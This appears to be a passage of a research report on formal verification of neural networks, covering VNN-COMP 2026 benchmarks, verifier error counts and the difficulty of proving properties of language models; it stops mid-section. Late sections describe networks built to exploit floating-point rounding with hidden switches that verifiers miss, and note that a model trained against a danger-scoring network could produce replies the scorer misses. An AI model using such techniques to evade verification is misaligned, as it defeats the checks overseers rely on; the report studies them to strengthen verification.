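The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. Vibecheck, a new tool that an AI model largely wrote, came second with 3,108. The 94 percent figure covers only the instances in this track, not all the questions people might ask about neural networks.

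An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a violation. α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and found 1,182 violations. Violations are often much easier to find, since one bad input is enough. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 85 percent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but produced only 27 percent as many proofs.

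Some of the results on the largest networks are also violations rather than proofs. One benchmark in the extended track, from the aerospace company Collins, has a network with 1.2 million inputs, and four tools solved all six of its instances by finding violations. In the regular track, the best tool solved 80 percent of the instances about networks that recognize traffic signs, again only by finding violations. Those networks round many of their numbers to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of them robust to even the smallest change tested.

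The mix of instances also affects the overall success rate. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Its networks are small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's success rate would be 91 percent.

Proposers also make benchmarks harder or easier. For the image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they discarded images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. They also made the CIFAR-100 benchmark easier by keeping only two of the four networks it had in 2022. In the benchmark based on YOLO, a well-known system for finding objects in images, they replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. These changes make sense for a competition, because an instance that every tool solves, or none, doesn't help rank them. But the percentage of instances solved then depends on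 the proposers' choices. Measuring coverage would require a representative sample of the networks and requirements that people want to verify, and VNN-COMP doesn't try to assemble one.

Members of teams with a tool in the 2026 competition proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed or helped to propose seven. The team doesn't seem to have chosen easy problems for its own tool, since 147 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve come from those seven. Still, people who build verifiers tend to propose problems that a verifier can at least attempt.

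### Progress on a fixed set of problems

Progress is easiest to measure on benchmarks whose problems have stayed the same. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of the 45 collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

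The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 instances. Each tool therefore took at most 87 minutes to check all 45 networks for the property that had taken Reluplex over 110 hours.

Faster hardware explains part of the gain, as all three tools used a GPU. But nnenum, which ran on ordinary processors, also solved 98 percent of the instances, so better algorithms must account for much of the gain. Splitting is essential even for networks this small, since SuperSimple, which does none, solved only half of the instances.

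Verifiers have become much faster on a network whose size has not changed in nine years. Results on the larger networks in other benchmarks are mixed.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Solved by the best tool | Proofs / violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 139 / 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 123 / 0 |
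| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 127 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% | 139 / 39 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 20 / 12 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% | 8 / 12 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 18 / 0 |

The figure for vision transformers, which apply the attention mechanism of language models to images, comes from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, at about a second each. This result is hard to trust without further checks, because ACT produced ten wrong results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's proposers had also removed the images for which an attack found a violation, so a tool that always output "holds" would probably have scored just as well.

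### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Size does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has a 100% solve rate, while the vision transformers, with about 1/1,800 as many parameters, have the lowest.

Parameter count is a poor measure of how much work a network takes to verify. The first layer of VGG16 slides 64 small filters across an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The filters have only 1,792 parameters in total, but the layer contains 3.2 million ReLUs, one for each filter at each position. A later layer connects 25,088 numbers to 4,096 neurons. It has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 ReLUs. A verifier can handle a weighted sum exactly, however many weights it contains, so the additional parameters require more memory and arithmetic but few approximations.

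The input domain matters even more. According to Ladner and colleagues, the VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Filters in the first layer cover three by three pixels, so changing one pixel can affect only nine positions, which contain 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The rest keep their original values. The affected region widens in later layers, but the verifier starts with a problem far smaller than the network.

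The running times suggest that most of the instances are of this easy kind. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on the largest network in the competition, and 15 of the proofs took only 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average time limit of 1,200. Vibecheck solved one of these three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none.

The other two benchmarks with tens of millions of parameters have very few inputs. In cGAN, one network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and has to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The picture has thousands of pixels, but only five numbers determine it: the requested distance and four that control the scenery. A verifier can therefore split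 the input box instead of the neurons. Halving the box along all five dimensions gives 32 pieces, while doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small color image gives 2^3072, or about 10^925.

In TLL Verify Bench, the networks have two inputs and a special structure that allows fast algorithms. The proposer rewrote them as ordinary layered networks so that more tools could read them. This filled the layers with zeros, so many of the 67 million parameters in the largest network have no effect.

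A benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates the same point in reverse, by making networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It takes instances from earlier competitions and turns stable neurons into unstable ones. There is a simple way to do this. Suppose a neuron is always on, so that its output equals its input z, and let c be a number that z can be either above or below. Then

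z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

Two neurons with unstable inputs can replace a stable neuron, and the next layer can recombine them so that the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Such changes affected most tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, five others solved between 47 and 90 percent, and SuperSimple solved 43 percent.

Unlike VGG16, the vision transformers are tiny, but all 3,072 of their inputs can vary at once, and attention multiplies varying numbers by each other. The proposers had already simplified the models as much as they reasonably could. One has two layers and the other three, each has three attention heads, and both use an easier kind of normalization than a standard transformer. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier has to check changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness scale, a single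 step in a normal image file. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved within the 100-second limit, which was more than a third of all its failures in the regular track.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can use *certified training* to make a network easier to verify, though the network is usually less accurate as a result. The training process computes limits on the network's outputs over a small box of inputs around each example, much as a verifier would, and penalizes the network when the limits are too loose to guarantee the right answer.

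Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for a new benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out, and those alone took about 35 days of computing.

Two of the networks differ only in width, and comparing them shows why the timeouts matter. Both classify small photographs, and their classifications should stay the same when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255.

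| | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Correct and proved robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timed out | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The verifier proved robustness for 66.0 percent of images on the standard network and 60.3 percent on the wider one. Some of the images that timed out may also be robust, so the true share could be as high as 72.6 percent for the standard network and 74.6 percent for the wider one. Because of these timeouts, the results don't show which network is more robust.

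Certified training also lowers accuracy more when the changes are larger. For changes of up to 8/255, the standard network classifies only 57 percent of unchanged images correctly, which few developers would accept in a product, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35 percent.

For the competition, Kaulen picked ten images per network. α,β-CROWN had earlier solved two of them in under 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, or 63.3 percent. Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20. The 63.3 percent rate is far below the 95 percent for the full test sets because the selection favors hard cases. The result still shows some progress. α,β-CROWN had earlier solved only 24 of the 60 in under 100 seconds, so at least 14 of the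 38 it solved in the competition were harder ones.

A related method trains a network to satisfy a *Lipschitz bound*, meaning that its output can never change by more than K times the change in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this suits transformers badly. Attention is useful because it responds strongly to some parts of the input and ignores others, and a bound on the whole network suppresses this selectivity. In the experiments the paper cites, networks lost accuracy, and the guarantees they gained covered only very small changes to the input.

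### Language models

No benchmark in the competition involves proving something about a large language model. The closest is safeNLP, whose tasks include detecting when a user asks a chatbot if it is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark reduces each list to 30 numbers. A classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier examines only this classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model, which does most of the interpretation.

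Verifying the language model itself for every prompt up to some length is hard because the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without examining its internals, may have to try every one of them. The tools in VNN-COMP do examine the internals, which lets them cover a whole box of inputs at once instead of trying each input. But they need the box to be small, and a box that contained every possible prompt would be enormous. The paper therefore recommends restricting proofs to sets of prompts with a simple description, such as all those that match a certain pattern.

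Most researchers so far have instead proved robustness around individual prompts, as Liu and colleagues did for small transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to a much larger model, the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Its method certifies a sample when it proves that the model's first choice for the next token stays the same under all sufficiently small numerical changes. The paper reports tests on 50 samples for each size of change.

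However, these certificates are weaker than the proofs in the previous section. Comparing the first choice with each of the other 50,256 tokens would take too much computation, so the method checks only the 20 leading tokens directly. To rule out the rest, it estimates how fast the model's outputs can change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, two of the certificates were false, and an attack changed the model's first choice. A larger factor avoids those two errors but doesn't guarantee that there are no others, because the rate of change is still only an estimate. According to the paper, the most immediate way to extend the method to larger changes is to find a proper mathematical bound on that rate.

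Researchers who insist on soundness usually give up completeness instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes applying CORA, one of the competition's zonotope tools, to language models, and notes that for large networks the best verifiers usually return sound but incomplete results. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on language models. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) among that team's recent papers, with the subtitle "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose sets of values, so the aim is a shape that more closely fits the values computed inside a transformer.

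One way around the difficulty is to change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one small mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a symbolic program, adjusts the model around it, and then proves several properties of the mechanism over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. This approach is partway toward code distillation, and the paper states that it "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

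### The distance to frontier models

VGG16 joined the competition in 2022 and was still the largest network on the list in 2026. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. It uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, or about 230 times VGG16's total, but a verifier has to cover every input in the domain, and different inputs can activate different parameters. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the vision transformers, on which α,β-CROWN solved 61.5 percent of the instances.

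More computing power alone might close more of this gap than one would expect. If a fully connected network is widened until it has 7,000 times as many parameters, each layer has about 85 times as many neurons. CROWN's computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so it increases about 600,000-fold. A bound that takes ten seconds on one GPU would then take 70 days, or about a minute if the work could be divided evenly among 100,000 GPUs and the memory sufficed. Large AI companies have clusters of that size.

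The greater obstacle is that the bound would probably be too loose to prove anything. Approximation errors build up from layer to layer, and the largest language models have many more layers than the transformers Liu and colleagues verified, which had at most six. To tighten the bound, the verifier would have to split the problem into cases. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, using 100,000 GPUs instead of one would let it handle only about 17 more neurons in the same time.

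## Which properties can verifiers check, and over which inputs?

About two thirds of the 3,373 queries in the 2026 regular track concern inputs close to a single known one, such as a photograph or a sentence. A proof about one photograph doesn't show what the network does with a different photograph. A few benchmarks have much broader requirements, such as that a controller keeps a machine safe starting from any state within certain limits, but their networks are tiny.

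### Small changes to one input

The queries about vision transformers use pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, and let each of a picture's 3,072 numbers rise or fall by at most one of its 256 levels. A single proof covers up to 3^3072, or about 10^1466, pictures, far more than anyone could test. These are still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7398 possible pictures of this size, and a person could hardly tell them apart.

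Local robustness is popular partly because researchers can specify it without formally defining a class such as "cat". Nobody has a formula that separates pictures of cats from all other pictures, but a person can label one photograph, and the specification extends that label to pictures that look the same. This doesn't work for a much wider box around the photograph, because the box would also contain pictures of dogs, which need a different label.

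Requiring robustness around every possible picture doesn't work either, because any classifier that gives more than one answer violates the requirement. If a network correctly labels a cat photograph and a dog photograph, we can turn one into the other by moving each pixel value at most one level per round. This takes at most 255 rounds, and the label must change in at least one of them, so a one-level change is enough to alter it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a weaker version called confidence-based robustness, which applies to all inputs but tolerates a change of label close to the boundary between two labels.

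Some benchmarks replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that a product might encounter. MetaRoom has 100 networks that recognize objects in a room, and its queries concern very small camera movements, such as a shift of 0.00001 meters (a hundredth of a millimeter) along one axis or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covers that shift in both directions, it takes 50,000 proofs to cover one meter of travel in a straight line.

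Even so, the verifier has to prove more than the user needs. As the camera moves along a line, its pictures trace a curve, but verifiers usually work with boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark sets the limits of the box to each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. With 5,376 inputs, nearly all of the box consists of pictures that the camera would never take. A proof for the box also covers the curve, but the verifier may find a violation on a picture that cannot occur.

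### Every state of a machine

When each input is a physical quantity, engineers can state a requirement without starting from a known example. For example, the ACAS Xu networks must not report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this requirement as intervals for the networks' five inputs and a comparison of output scores. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties.

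The cersyve benchmark covers every state of a machine within fixed limits. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of how the machine moves and a neural certificate V, which marks some states as safe to be in. Suppose that V marks a state x when V(x) ≤ 0, and let next(x) be the state one step later. The verifier has to prove two things for all x in the box:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
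- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(next(x)) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts in a marked state is then in a marked state after one step, and so after two steps, and so on. It stays safe forever, although the verifier examined only a single step. (A certificate that marks no states at all would also pass, so users need to check separately that it marks enough of them.)

These networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 queries, proving six and finding violations in the other six. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, found all six violations but proved nothing. The even split is probably because the benchmark includes each certificate both as first trained and after fine-tuning.

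Such a proof depends on the model of the machine. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on quadrotor stability, replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The verifier then doesn't have to handle the sines and cosines in the real equations, but the proof doesn't account for the approximation error.

### Relations between runs and between networks

Other requirements compare two runs of the same network. Some databases use a network to estimate how many records a search will return, and the estimate shouldn't fall when the search becomes broader. This is an example of *monotonicity*, the property that if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). A violation consists of two inputs, so the verifier has to search over pairs, which doubles the number of input variables.

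The verifier also has to track both runs together. The two-neuron function from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never decreases. But a verifier that bounds each run separately can only establish that both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, so it cannot rule out that f(x′) is as much as 0.5 lower than f(x).

Until recently, the competition's specification language could not express such a query directly, because VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. Proposers therefore merged several copies of a network into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then cannot reuse what it derives about one copy when analyzing another. The merged network also differs from the deployed one.

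Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, announced version 2.0 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. Users can now write a query about several networks and declare that two of them are identical or *isomorphic*. Isomorphic networks have the same structure but different weights, for example after a developer retrains a network or rounds its weights to save memory. A user can then ask for a proof that the rounded network's outputs stay close to the original's. Queries can also put conditions on values in hidden layers, specify the number format, and cover networks with several inputs, such as a picture and data about it.

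All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came in both versions, so none of their queries needed the new features. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 queries each, exist only in version 2.0. One concerns monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and another, called isomorphic ACAS Xu, presumably compares pairs of these networks.

Every query still describes a violation as a list of conditions on the values of a fixed number of networks. These conditions are built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". To prove a requirement, a user must therefore be able to express a violation of it in arithmetic.

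### Why the broadest proofs concern few inputs

Even when a property comes from a precise physical law, a proof may cover only a narrow range of inputs. In the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, a neural network predicts how to run generators to meet demand. The specifications are engineering requirements that power balance at each node, no line carry more than its limit, and generators and voltages stay within their ranges. The formulas for the violations include sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the benchmark's proposers built the formulas into the network. The queries have 22 to 402 inputs and cover only demand patterns near one with a known workable solution. They also allow a tolerance, because the network's predictions meet the constraints only approximately.

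| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | A range of encounters between two aircraft |
| Power grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | Surroundings of one pattern of demand |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | One picture, with changes of one level |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | One camera position, with tiny movements |

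Wider boxes make more neurons unstable, which slows verification and explains part of this pattern. Large networks can be exceptions if they have few inputs, as in the cGAN benchmark, which had five. The pattern also depends on what the inputs mean. Engineers can say what a controller should do for any combination of its inputs, which are quantities such as angles and speeds. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so there is no comparable rule for a picture classifier's whole input space, and a faster verifier would not provide one.

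### What a proof about safeNLP covers

In the safeNLP benchmark, the inputs are sentences. One of its two datasets concerns a European Union law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

The proposers constructed each query in four steps:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognize, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine.
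2. They produced variants of it by changing characters and words, and used a language model called Vicuna to rephrase the whole sentence.
3. An encoder called Sentence-BERT turned every variant into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box that contains all these vectors.

The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. If it succeeds, the classifier correctly handles every variant the proposers generated and any other sentence whose vector falls inside the box.

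Because the encoder lies outside the proof, nothing guarantees that a new phrasing of the question will produce a vector inside the box. To estimate roughly how often it would, suppose the box is drawn around n variants and the new one comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the ranking, and it stays within the old limits unless it is the highest or lowest, so its chance of staying within them is (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the 30 coordinates varied independently, the chance of landing inside the box would be that number to the 30th power, which is about 5 percent for 20 variants and 55 percent for 100. Real coordinates are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a box around a few examples can easily miss most sentences with the same meaning.

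The box may also contain points that it shouldn't. Most of its points are not the vector of any sentence, and some might belong to sentences with a different meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Their simplest example is a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. A query can state that x is either 0 or 1, but each such alternative adds computation, so users usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier then also has to check values such as 0.97, which correspond to neither answer.

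The specification language Vehicle lets users state a requirement in terms of the original problem and define how to translate that problem into numbers. It then generates the low-level queries. This works well when the translation is a simple formula, such as a unit conversion, but in safeNLP a language model does the translation.

Finally, the chatbot has a legal duty to recognize the question and answer it truthfully, but the benchmark does not test the answer.

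### Networks that steer a machine over time

Controllers raise another difficulty because each output changes the next input. A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for 12 benchmarks, which have 2 to 12 state variables and controllers of at most a thousand neurons.

The tools start with a box of possible states and bound the commands the controller could give. They then use the equations of motion to enclose all the states the machine could reach by the next control step, and repeat the process. Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from it, so the errors can accumulate until the result is useless.

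| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proof from all four tools |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | Proof from two tools |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proof only for a smaller starting box |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Open |

The benchmarks comprised 23 problems, counting each controller and starting condition separately. At least one tool settled 21 of them, proving the requirement in 14 and finding a violation in seven. The pole on a cart is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the requirement only after the box of starting states was shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. Every tool failed on the spacecraft, although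 it looks safe in simulation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear requirement that limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target.

Even the successful proofs cover short periods and narrow starting conditions. The quadrotor's starting position and velocity may vary by 0.4 in each direction. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, had to divide this box of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a box a hundred times narrower in all six dimensions.

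The results also depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time. A fourth, immrax, models controllers as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and the same controller fails under that model. In another benchmark, a pilot may respond to each collision warning with any of several accelerations, and the aircraft should stay apart whatever the pilot chooses. The tools tested only fixed strategies. The system was safe from two of four starting conditions if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but from only one if the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together.

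### "Never helps make a biological weapon"

Safety advocates are often concerned with a different kind of requirement, such as that a language model never gives anyone substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer who wants to prove this needs a specification with a set of inputs, a description of the output and a condition that the output must meet.

The set of inputs could be all conversations up to the model's maximum length. This set is precisely defined, because a conversation is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, but it is not a box, and a box that encloses the vectors of all tokens also contains vectors that correspond to no text. Limiting the proof to conversations that people might really have would reduce the work, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The limit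 would also be risky for a misuse requirement, because an attacker would look for conversations outside it.

The output is easier to define, at least in principle. A language model computes scores for the next token, a program picks one, and the model runs again with that token added. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 rounds, as many as in the cart-pole example, but with a far larger network. The specification would also have to cover every token that the program might pick at random.

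Verifiers have no output condition to check, because no known formula determines whether a text gives substantial help with a weapon. That depends on biology, what the reader already knows, and what other sources provide. A paragraph on growing bacteria may be harmless in one conversation but supply the missing step towards a weapon in another.

Developers could substitute a property that a formula can express, but each substitute changes the requirement. They could forbid a list of words or genetic sequences, but a simple filter can enforce that without any proof about the network, and a paraphrase gets around it. They could also collect dangerous requests and prove that the model's reply begins with a refusal under all small changes to each request. As in safeNLP, the proof would not cover requests phrased in other ways, and a reply that begins with a refusal may still go on to help.

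The most general substitute is a second network that scores replies for danger. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to include both the model and this second network, so a developer could ask for a proof that the score always stays below some threshold. But if the second network gives some dangerous replies low scores, the model could produce exactly those and still satisfy the specification. Training the model until the proof succeeds might even make it more likely to produce them.

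Replacing the model with ordinary code would not supply the missing definition of dangerous help. The developer of a program that answers questions in natural language would need the same definition before proving that the program avoids giving such help. Vericoding would need it too, since it begins with a specification. The difficulty of writing such requirements is therefore no reason to prefer code to networks, and any advantage of code must come from requirements that someone can already state.

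## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

Even for a precisely stated requirement, the answer "holds" is only as reliable as the verifier that gives it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that "holds", unlike "violated", comes with no evidence a user could check. A user who doubts the answer can try a second verifier, but it may run out of time or contain the same bug.

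### What the error counts measure

VNN-COMP publishes an error count for each tool, but the count combines two kinds of error. In one, a tool returns "holds" and another tool finds a valid violation. A user who trusted the "holds" result would deploy an unsafe network. In the other, a tool returns "violated" but its counterexample is missing or doesn't violate the property. This is less dangerous because the user can detect the error by checking the counterexample.

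| Tool (2026, regular track) | Accepted "holds" | Accepted "violated" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |

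Most of Agate's errors seem to be of the less dangerous kind. In the results published by Ladner and colleagues, its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples as the tool wrote them out. On safeNLP, where 662 properties are violated, Agate lost points on 661 instances, so it probably gave the right answer with unusable evidence. The bug may not explain every error. Agate also lost points on 15 of the 69 power-grid instances. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of those 69, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least eight.

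The safeNLP benchmark accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. The published totals don't separate wrong proofs from bad counterexamples, so they don't show how often either tool reported an unsafe network as safe.

The counts can also miss errors, because a wrong "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a violation. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if no output within the range it found would be a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them and had only two recorded errors of any kind. A tool with no listed errors may therefore have made some that no other tool caught.

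*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case from 2023, when the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. No competitor found a violation, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be a similar case. Seven of ACT's ten errors came from a single benchmark with 64 true properties and eight violated ones. ACT received credit there for all 64 proofs but for only one violation.

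### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can give a misleading answer, because its proof usually assumes the network calculates with real numbers. Actual networks use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. The order of the terms can therefore change a sum. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps 24 binary digits, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1.

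A neuron may add up thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the machine handles at once, so the same weights give slightly different functions on different machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the standard file formats for networks don't record enough detail to determine which function will run. A few researchers instead write out the whole network as a C program and verify that. Although the result is code, it still consists of the same unreadable weights.

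In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by at most 0.000001.

| Tool (2025) | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | none listed | 19 |
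| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | none listed | 2 |

A more lenient rule for accepting counterexamples produced more errors because each newly accepted counterexample contradicted the tools that had answered "holds". Each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its error count rose. Some of the rejected proofs may still have been correct, because a property that is true as written can become false when the organizers relax its limits after the tools have answered.

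The 2026 rule is meant to avoid this. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input domain, and the organizers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that answered "holds" loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its ten points, but no other tool loses any. Two tools that contradict each other can therefore both score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the status of a borderline input still depends on how the network runs.

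### Networks built to exploit rounding

In an ordinary network, floating-point rounding matters only if a property comes very close to failing. But Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary who might choose the inputs or even the weights. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified as robust, and shows how someone who can modify a network can make the verifier CROWN give wrong results.

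Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a switch inside a network. The simplest version is a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right. It outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic never encounters the 0. The rest of the network behaves normally only when the output is 1. The resulting handwritten-digit classifier correctly labeled 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

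Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added. On one GPU, with the same software, a network of this kind was right on 0.11 percent of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11 percent when it processed them in batches of ten. All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected this switch but missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch, although the hardest order switch never activated in any of the deployment settings tried. Four verifiers caught an order switch of medium difficulty, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because nothing in the verifiers' methods guarantees detection.

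More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since the proof would still be about a different function from the one the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine the network runs on. If the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every sum are fixed and known, bound propagation that follows them exactly also covers the deployed network, but only on that setup. A worldwide hardware standard like the one Tegmark and Omohundro propose could make these details easier to keep fixed.

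*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a formally verified tool can fail in the same way. The paper examines a certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. Suppose the winning class at input x outscores another class by m, and this lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance from x. If m > Lε for every other class, all inputs within distance ε get the same label as x. The certifier does this calculation in exact fractions, and its developers had proved it correct for networks that use real numbers.

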